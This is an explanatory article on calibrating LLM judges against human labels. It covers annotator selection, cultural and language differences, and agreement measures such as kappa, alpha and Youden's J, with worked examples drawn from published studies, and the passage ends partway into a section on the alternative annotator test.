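# Calibrating LLM judges against human labels and measuring their biases across languages

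## What is an LLM judge, and what does calibrating it mean?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or ranks the output of another system, usually another language model, in place of human raters. A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a travel blog post is engaging or a medical explanation leaves out something important. People can assess these things, but they are slow and expensive, while an LLM judge returns a verdict in seconds. Some of its verdicts will differ from the ones people would have given, so anyone who relies on the judge needs to know how many differ and in which direction. Most of what researchers call calibration is an attempt to measure these differences and correct for them.

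### What the judge receives and returns

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists four inputs to an LLM judge: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item under evaluation and, optionally, a reference. In practice, the judge's prompt contains a user's question, one or more responses, a rubric (the written criteria for a good response) and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a label or a choice, often with a few sentences of explanation.

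In pointwise judging, the judge grades one response on its own. With the standard prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge writes a short explanation and then gives a rating from 1 to 10, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. For example, given a question about business etiquette in Japan and one answer, a judge might comment on what the answer covers and end with "Rating: 8". *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the judge marks one student's solution to a mathematics problem against a rubric and a reference answer.

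In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a man buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One assistant gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, declared $295 correct, although it easily found the right total, $280, when given the question alone. The assistants' answers had misled it, and this is the main reason for putting a reference answer in the prompt. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the ordinary prompt. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had already worked out, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

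Pairwise judging gets expensive when there are many systems to compare, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six models make 15 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Pointwise judging scales well, but it can miss small differences between two responses, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

A reward model is similar to a prompted judge, but developers train it to output a number for each response, and it normally needs no rubric. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, it scores each response separately, and the response with the higher number counts as the preferred one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example built on the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The reward model ranked a response that challenges the premise above one that accepts it, which scored −4.51. Unlike a mark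 out of ten, that score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the model's other scores or with a threshold that somebody has chosen.

### Where people use judges

LLM judges are most familiar from benchmarks. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. In safety tests, a judge decides whether a model's reply to a dangerous request is harmful. An output filter similarly scores responses in a live product and blocks any whose score crosses a threshold.

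Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences, and developers then train another model to favour responses that the reward model scores highly. A pairwise judge can supply the preferences instead of people. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this learning from AI feedback and lists it among the main applications of pairwise judging.

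A benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. Filtering and most training use each verdict individually, so a judge that is good enough for a benchmark may not be good enough for them.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of the method. They collected human preferences through MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to coding, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Chatbot Arena gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers of six models, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with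 each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also found that LLM judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and perhaps their own answers, but their abstract summarised the main result as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans.

The 85% figure excludes ties. It covers only comparisons in which both judges named a winner, where two random judges would agree half the time. On the first-turn questions, this left 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% by chance. The 85% also depended on which models were competing, with agreement at about 70% for closely matched pairs and approaching 100% for lopsided ones. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans about as often as humans agreed with each other. That was an impressive result in 2023, but it was measured on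 English chat questions.

Researchers soon applied LLM judges to new tasks and languages. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety, but expected similar methods to work there with a modified prompt. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models, credits MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with establishing the usefulness of judges and lists extensions to reasoning and safety. Researchers had even more reason to use judges in other languages, where human raters are harder to find and the older automatic metrics are poor. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases. Boughorbel and Hawasly translated MT-Bench into Arabic in 2023 and kept the same judge because of evidence that it was reliable in English. Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only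 in English. Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on its multilingual coverage. These judges may have worked well in Arabic, Italian and Nepali, but the studies did not check whether they did.

### The two-by-two table

An agreement rate mixes two different mistakes, accepting a bad response and rejecting a good one. To separate them, take 100 responses that carry both a human label (the verdict of one or more people, which serves as the reference) and a verdict from the judge:

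| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: correct** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **People: incorrect** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of responses people label correct that the judge also labels correct, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of responses people label incorrect that the judge also labels incorrect, here 28 of 40, or 70%. This judge is lenient. It accepts 12 incorrect responses and rejects 6 correct ones, so its raw score is 66% correct, compared with 60% from the human labels. Most papers publish the raw score.

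The overall agreement here is 82%, close to the famous figure from 2023. If the same judge grades a weaker model, one that people find correct in only 20 cases out of 100, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it accepts 18 of the 20 good responses and 24 of the 80 bad ones. Agreement falls to 74%, and the raw score is 42%, more than double the true value. The judge does worse here only because more of the responses are bad, and it is less accurate on those. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, which has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity and gives every model a score of 100%.

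A rating from 1 to 10 fits into this table only after someone picks a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off generally raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. "Positive" does not necessarily mean good. In a safety test the positive class is often "harmful", and sensitivity is then the share of harmful responses that the judge catches.

### Three things called calibration

Calibrating a judge sometimes means adjusting it so that its verdicts match people's more closely. The usual methods are a clearer rubric, a different threshold, further training, or labelled examples in the prompt, which according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) "calibrate the model toward the desired decision style". When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped 77.5% of the time, up from 65%, but they warned that a more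 consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

In statistics and machine learning, calibration more often refers to confidence. Suppose a judge attaches 90% confidence to each of 50 verdicts. If it is well calibrated, about 45 of them will match the human label. A judge that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it makes many errors. If a calibrated judge's confidence varies from item to item, people can use it to choose which verdicts to recheck.

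In the remaining sense, calibrating means correcting the reported average. Lee and colleagues first estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a batch of items that have both a human label and the judge's verdict. The judge alone then grades the test set, which is usually much larger, and a formula uses the two estimates to correct the raw score. For the judge in the table, this would correct the raw 66% to 60%.

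This correction doesn't change any individual verdict, so the 12 bad responses that the judge accepted are still accepted, and nobody knows which they are. That hardly matters for a leaderboard, which shows only the average. But the correction is useless for a filter, which acts on each verdict, so the operator has to change the judge or its threshold. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a judge "has been calibrated" unless they know which of these procedures was used.

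### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little text and little labelled data available for training models, though there is no fixed threshold for how little. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed definition. Some authors meant a shortage of data, while others meant few speakers, missing software or political neglect. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that research papers had described as low-resource or with a similar term, ranging from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

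The most cited yardstick comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as the measure of unlabelled text, and sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes:

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
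| 1, Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Doğruöz and colleagues treat classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, though they acknowledge that the scheme predates today's language models. Of the 33 multilingual judge papers they surveyed, 19 include at least one low-resource language by this definition, but only 13 do if class 3 is excluded.

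The Joshi classes are also coarse. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks and other resources that exist for them, and the classes explained only 61% of the variation in scores. Scores within Class 0 ranged from 0 to 60. Nearly half of the languages in that class had at least one digital resource, and the rest had none.

The other common measure is a language's share of web text, which gives a continuous scale and is easy to update. Zhou and colleagues use the share of pages in Common Crawl, an open archive of the web that feeds many training datasets. According to Common Crawl (2024), software assigns each page a main language from a list of 160, which leaves out thousands of languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text, tested eight popular detectors on it, and found that detection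 is unreliable for many smaller languages. A language's tiny web share may partly reflect pages that the software assigned to another language.

Web share and the Joshi classes can also rank widely spoken languages differently. Among sites built with HTML5, W3Techs (2025) put Arabic at 0.5%, level with Greek, and Chinese at 1.0%, level with Indonesian. Arabic and Mandarin are both in Joshi's top class, and Indonesian is two classes below. Part of the gap comes from counting whole websites. *ENGLISH@WEB*, an OBDILCI project on measuring languages online, criticises this shortcut for inflating the share of English.

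Both measures depend on how people and software label languages. Massoud and Ahmadi give the example of Malay, which scores 24 on their index despite having roughly 250 million speakers in their population data. Most of the text and models from the wider Malay family are labeled "Indonesian", and Indonesian ranks eleventh in the world. A judge might therefore handle Malay quite well, but checking this requires human labels in Malay, because Malay's Joshi class and share of the web can't show whether it does.

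## Whose judgements should the judge be compared with?

Researchers measure a judge's errors against human labels, so a mistake in the labels looks like a mistake by the judge. The choice of annotators (the people who do the labelling) also matters, because a judge can match one group's labels well and another's badly.

### How researchers build a set of human labels

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five annotators per item is common practice. Checks on judges often use fewer. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8% of them, and then worked alone on separate batches. The judges agreed less with the first annotator than with the second. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first annotator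 had accepted, which the researchers attributed to the judge's stricter reading of borderline cases. But the annotators' final samples contained different claims, so the first annotator's sample may have been harder.

Small panels also hide disagreement. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), dozens of people rated each conversation as safe or unsafe, and they split almost evenly on about a quarter of them, with 15 to 25 votes on either side. When opinion is evenly split, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree one time in four, so the label will look certain.

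On a fixed budget, more annotators per item means fewer items, and researchers disagree about which to prefer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best design varied with the data and the measure. Extra items are probably more useful when only the majority verdict matters, but measuring how divided people are requires more annotators per item.

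Annotators should work from the same instructions as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them, an expert labelled 320 responses using the codebook from the judge's prompt. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The annotators for *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a paper on summarising meetings, did not confer and had to give a one-line reason for every label. However, they checked lists of facts that the judge had extracted, so they could not catch any facts it had left out.

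The answer format also matters. Suppose annotators must say whether a comment is toxic, yes or no, and a careful reader could defend either answer. If people tend to answer "no" in such cases and the judge tends to answer "yes", they will seem to disagree even though each would accept the other's answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting annotators mark every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers.

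When annotators disagree, researchers have to combine their answers into one label. The three students who labelled answers for *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) settled disagreements by majority vote. Other researchers take the mean or the median, while *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the lower of two scores, so an explanation gets a high mark only if both annotators give it one. These rules can produce different labels from the same answers. For example, if two annotators give a response 5 and 3 and the pass mark is 4, the response passes on the mean but fails on the lower score.

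Annotators also need to know the language and the subject. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tests whether audio models comply with harmful requests spoken in five European languages or in a mixture of two. A native speaker checked the test sentences and rejected some, including a German–Italian one with the wrong article before "guida" and a plural verb after a singular subject. In specialist fields, annotators need expertise as well as fluency. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study by Rolshoven and colleagues in which lawyers rated summaries of court decisions. The judge's scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.26 overall, and at 0.07 on matters such as clarity. A lay annotator could have rated the clarity, but probably not whether a summary cited the right articles of law.

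### Why disagreement among people limits the judge

If two annotators agree on 80 items out of 100, a judge can match at most one of them on each of the other 20, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 90%. A judge can therefore beat the 80% agreement between the annotators. Researchers often call that figure the "ceiling", but it is a benchmark for human performance.

This benchmark, agreement among human annotators, varies widely. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets in which kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranges from 0.09 to 0.94. When agreement is high, disagreements among annotators can't explain a judge's errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967, so any large gap between their ratings and the judge's probably came from the judge's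 errors.

A judge can look better than it is when people agree less with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the hardest task was to sort what happened to a chatbot's claim into four categories. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between the two experts, which the paper takes as a sign that the categories are difficult. But when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time, so the judge also had a problem of its own that the similar kappas concealed.

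Averaging the human scores can make a judge look better than any person. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. These figures are not comparable, because the mean cancels out much of the experts' individual noise. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives the same explanation for a similar result. A fairer test compares one expert with the mean of the other 15. If every pair of experts correlates at 0.158, that correlation works out to about 0.34, which is still below the judge's 0.715 but much closer to it.

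He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, ran this kind of test on three software engineering benchmarks, using Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For one task, people rated how well programmers' messages explained changes to their code. On the messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the rest, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

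They also found that comparing a judge with people on contested items can be misleading. On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo seemed far ahead of the human raters. But a person put in the judge's place had a similar lead when the items were chosen by how much the other raters disagreed. Choosing items because certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will score badly on them. Across all items, the best judge from each of the original studies scored below the human baseline, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. *Beyond correlation* (2024) had found the same pattern, with judges rivalling people where the human labels were noisy and falling well behind where people agreed.

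### Random and stratified samples

The simplest way to choose items for labelling is at random. Agreement and error rates in a random sample are unbiased estimates of the rates in the full test set, but the sample will contain few examples of anything rare. In SpeechJBB, the judge (GPT-4.1) sorted replies into refusals, deflections (off-topic answers) and "jailbroken" replies that complied with the harmful request. On average, 76% were refusals, 18% jailbroken and 5% deflections. A random sample of 180 replies would have contained only about ten deflections.

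Ceccatelli and colleagues stratified their sample by the judge's label, drawing 60 replies from each category. They also balanced it across four conditions: one language, English mixed with another language, German mixed with Italian, and sentences with added nonsense words. Two annotators, both native in English, German and Italian, agreed on 86.7% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.80. The judge agreed with one annotator on 80.6% of the replies and with the other on 89.4%, an average of 85%.

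A sample with equal numbers from each of the judge's labels over-represents the rare labels, so its overall rates don't apply to the full test set without reweighting. Suppose a safety judge grades 10,000 replies, flagging 500 as harmful and passing 9,500. Annotators label 100 replies from each group and find that 80 of the flagged replies and 2 of the passed ones are harmful. Each flagged reply in the sample represents 5 in the full set, and each passed reply represents 95. The judge therefore caught an estimated 80 × 5 = 400 harmful replies and missed an estimated 2 × 95 = 190.

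| | Sample as drawn | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 89% | 97% |
| Sensitivity (harmful replies caught) | 98% | 68% |
| Specificity (safe replies passed) | 83% | 99% |
| Share of replies that people call harmful | 41% | 5.9% |

Without reweighting, this judge seems to catch nearly all the harmful replies. With reweighting, the estimate is that it misses about a third. Even that estimate is shaky, because it depends on just two harmful replies that annotators found among 100 the judge had passed. If they had found four, the estimated sensitivity would be 51%. Anyone worried about missed harm should spend more of the labelling budget on replies that the judge passed.

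Reweighting changes the SpeechJBB figures less, because the judge's agreement with people was similar for all three labels. Weighting each label by its average share raises that agreement from 85% to roughly 87%, and the agreement between annotators to about 89%.

The breakdown by label is more informative. Of the annotators' 24 disagreements, 21 were about whether a reply was a deflection or jailbroken, and none were about whether it was a refusal or jailbroken. In 23 of 120 comparisons, the judge also labelled a reply jailbroken when the annotator labelled it a deflection. Ceccatelli and colleagues point out that these disagreements don't affect the distinction between refusing and complying, but their jailbreak rates depend on the distinction between deflecting and complying.

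The judge's agreement with people fell from 87.8% on single languages to 76.7% on mixed German and Italian. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous replies, since the annotators also agreed with each other least on this mixture. But the annotators' agreement with each other fell by less than 5 points, while the judge's agreement with them fell by 11, so the mixture itself may explain part of the judge's drop. It is hard to tell with 45 replies per condition. The check also covered only three of the five languages and three of the ten mixtures, because of the languages the annotators knew. A reviewer only spot-checked French and Spanish, and could see the judge's verdict and reasons while doing so.

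### When people divide by culture

Disagreement can reflect differences between groups of people, as well as noise or ambiguous items. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called VOIR DIRE, which contains 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese. An image model generated them in matched pairs, and each pair shares a question that calls for a rating from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans, but fresh and reliable meals to many people in China.

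Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated every item. Agreement was good within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. There was practically no agreement between the groups, whose ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and whose average ratings differed by 1.77 points. Both groups could tell which culture an image came from, so they disagreed because their tastes differed.

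Six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, then rated the same items. Their ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators' than to the Americans', with average distances of 1.03 and 1.37 points. Nearly all of this lean came from the Chinese images, where the distances were 0.94 and 1.83. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images the Americans disliked, and on the contested items the Chinese annotators usually gave higher ratings than the Americans. Chinese models leaned only slightly further towards the Chinese ratings than American models did. When the researchers told the judges to answer as an American, five of the six still leaned towards the Chinese ratings on Chinese images. Adding five rated examples to the prompt strengthened the lean, even when Americans had supplied the ratings.

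This does not mean that judges generally favour Chinese taste. The researchers chose items likely to divide the two groups, and they note that which group the judges lean towards depends on which group is more generous on those items. In a smaller test with 60 real photographs, the judges leaned towards the Chinese annotators on Chinese images, but more strongly towards the Americans on American images. Ten annotators aged 24 to 30 are also a weak basis for conclusions about two countries.

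Reporting agreement with each group separately makes sense whatever the direction of the difference between groups. If Americans rate an image 1 and Chinese annotators rate it 5, a judge that answers 3 matches the average exactly but agrees with neither group. If the pool contains eight Americans and two Chinese annotators, agreement with the average mostly measures agreement with the Americans. Lee, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a judge that correlates at 0.50 with American ratings and 0.10 with Chinese ones. One combined number would hide that this judge is of little use for predicting what Chinese users think.

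One objection to reporting agreement separately by country is that some questions have one right answer. If annotators in one country mostly accept a wrong solution to an equation, the judge scores higher there by repeating the error. Separate reporting also splits the labels into smaller, noisier sets, and because people also differ by age, region and profession, there is no natural place to stop splitting. Lee, Sharma and colleagues accept part of this. They contrast matters of taste with code that either passes its tests or fails, and they dropped questions with a factual answer, such as whether a navy suit is appropriate for a law firm.

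Separate figures for each group therefore make sense for questions of taste, appropriateness or offence, when members of each group agree with one another but the groups differ. For factual questions, the label should come from an expert or a reference answer, whichever group is in the majority. Many rubrics contain both kinds of question. For example, whether a model refused a request is close to a matter of fact, but people can reasonably differ on whether its reply was offensive.

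### Finding qualified annotators

All of this assumes that researchers can find suitable annotators. Doğruöz and colleagues observe that human reference data is scarcest in the languages where judges are weakest. The 33 papers they surveyed covered only three languages of sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá) and no indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands.

Speaking the language may not be enough either, because annotators can misjudge a text in a dialect they don't know well. An Arabic speaker from Morocco may mistake an ordinary Iraqi expression for an error. Doğruöz and colleagues recommend that researchers document their annotators' language competence and subject expertise, and which population they represent. Researchers also have difficulty telling a personal habit from a shared norm when only one or two qualified people are available.

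Annotators may also use an LLM, either to translate a text they only half understand or to finish faster. Their labels are then no longer independent of the judge. Suppose an annotator working alone would agree with the judge on 75% of items, but copies a chatbot's answer on 30% of items, and the chatbot agrees with the judge 95% of the time. Measured agreement rises to 81%, although the judge is no better. If two annotators do this, their agreement with each other will probably rise too, so the usual check on label quality won't reveal the problem. Asking annotators for written reasons helps little, since a chatbot can write those too. Supervised sessions are safer, but harder to arrange when the few qualified speakers live far apart.

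## How is a judge's error rate measured?

Researchers who have human labels they trust still need to choose a measure for comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. The choice matters because the same judge can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people find 50 of 1,000 responses unsafe, and a judge calls all 1,000 safe. The judge agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every unsafe response.

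Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, people call 95% of the responses safe and the judge calls 100% safe, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. The lenient judge in the earlier two-by-two table matched people on 82 of 100 responses. Its chance agreement is 0.53, so its kappa is 0.62.

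*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 in ten studies. Researchers often call anything above 0.6 "substantial", but that is only a convention. An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

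That study chose kappa because lopsided labels were expected and kappa was considered robust to them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because it can fall sharply on lopsided labels even when agreement is high. Kappa gives a low score to a judge that always chooses the common label, but it can also do so to judges that do well on both labels. The second paper prefers PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) and Gwet's AC1, which are less affected by lopsided labels. However, the judge that calls everything safe would score 0.90 on PABAK and 0.95 on AC1, so a high score on either doesn't rule out a judge that always gives the same label.

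A large gap between agreement and kappa can also arise when the two figures treat ties differently. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and the paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. But if the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) are equally common, chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out and the kappa seems to include. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023, which included ties, gives a kappa of about 0.49 on the same assumption.

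Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa applies the same formula to a larger panel, using the share of pairs of raters who agree on each item. If two of three raters call a response safe and the third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees. When the judge is one of the raters, high agreement among the people can hide the judge's disagreement with them. In a panel of five people and a judge, only 5 of the 15 pairs include the judge.

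Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some labels are missing, and it can weight disagreements by size. On a five-point scale, researchers can count a 1 against a 5 as sixteen times as serious as a 4 against a 5, while ordinary kappa counts both the same. Like kappa, alpha tends to be low when nearly all the items have the same label.

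### Sensitivity, specificity and their denominators

Agreement, kappa and alpha each combine misses and false alarms into one number. Sensitivity (the share of positive items the judge labels positive) and specificity (the share of negative items it labels negative) measure them separately. If "unsafe" is the positive label, the judge that labels everything safe has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

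A safety judge's false negative rate is the share of unsafe responses that it misses, but it is easy to divide by all responses instead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) makes this mistake. Two experts checked 270 of a judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 26 unsafe responses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that the judge misses "1 in 10 violations", but 9.6% is 26 divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones.

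Their other figures give a rough count of the unsafe responses. The judge raised 10 false alarms, and 94.4% of the responses it flagged were really unsafe, so it must have caught about 168. Adding the 26 it missed gives about 194 unsafe responses, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The false positive rate changes even more, from the reported 3.7% (10 out of all 270 responses) to about 13% (10 out of the roughly 76 safe ones).

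### Youden's J and choosing a judge

It is hard to choose between two judges when one has the better sensitivity and the other the better specificity. Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, has a J of 0.60 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. The judge that calls everything safe has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

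Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right measure for choosing a judge that will compare models. If people would call a share x of a model's responses positive, the judge reports on average

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The gap between two models' raw scores is therefore J times the true gap, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference. In the earlier example, the lenient judge's raw scores for the two models were 66% and 42%, a gap of 24 points, which is 0.60 times the true gap of 40 points.

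Their other main argument is that J doesn't depend on how common each label is. The table shows the same lenient judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, grading three different models:

| Responses people call correct | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 74% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 71% | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Two teams could therefore report very different kappas for this judge simply because they tested it on different models.

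In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 90% to A's 85%, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 to B's 0.49. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, a common measure that doesn't count the negatives a judge gets right. The simulation was rather artificial because it drew the judges' error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, which made about half of the judges worse than guessing, and few real judges are that bad.

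J also doesn't account for random noise in the scores. In another of their examples, judge A catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses, while judge B catches 20% and never raises a false alarm. A has the higher J, at 0.225 compared with 0.20. If each judge graded 1,000 responses from each of two models with true violation rates of 18% and 22%, A would on average find a gap of 0.9 points with a standard error of 1.1, and B a gap of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.9. Both gaps are too small relative to their standard errors to establish which model is worse, but B's is slightly larger relative to its standard error.

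For a filter, the consequences of each kind of mistake matter more than J. In the example with 83 violations, judge A flags 196 responses, and two thirds of them are false alarms. A team that has to review every flag might prefer judge B, which flags 116. A team worried about severe harm might accept more false alarms than A raises if that meant fewer misses. Both teams need sensitivity and specificity reported separately, along with precision, the share of flagged responses that are real violations.

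Kappa and alpha are still useful for measuring how consistently raters apply a rubric when there is no correct answer. J also relies on the judge's error rates staying the same from one model to the next. That assumption matters again when researchers correct a raw score, and a low J is a warning sign for the correction.

### Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

When a judge gives ratings, researchers often want to know whether it puts responses in the same order as people do. Spearman's correlation compares the ranks. If there are no ties, it is

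1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. Kendall's tau counts pairs of items instead. It is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

Neither measure detects that a judge is uniformly too generous. If people rate three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect. But with a pass mark of 3, people pass one response and the judge passes all three. Researchers sometimes rank systems by their average scores and compare the judge's ranking with the human one. This correlation can be high even if the judge is poor on individual responses. With only four systems, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one exactly.

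Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response that people prefer. Guessing gives 50% if ties are left out and the better response is equally likely to come first or second. RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, lists the better response first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first response would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order.

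The result also depends on which pairs the judge is tested on. Measured by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. If both responses in every pair are in the same language, pairwise accuracy can't show whether the judge gives responses in that language lower scores overall.

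### Can a judge replace a human annotator?

None of these measures comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For categorical labels, it works like this:

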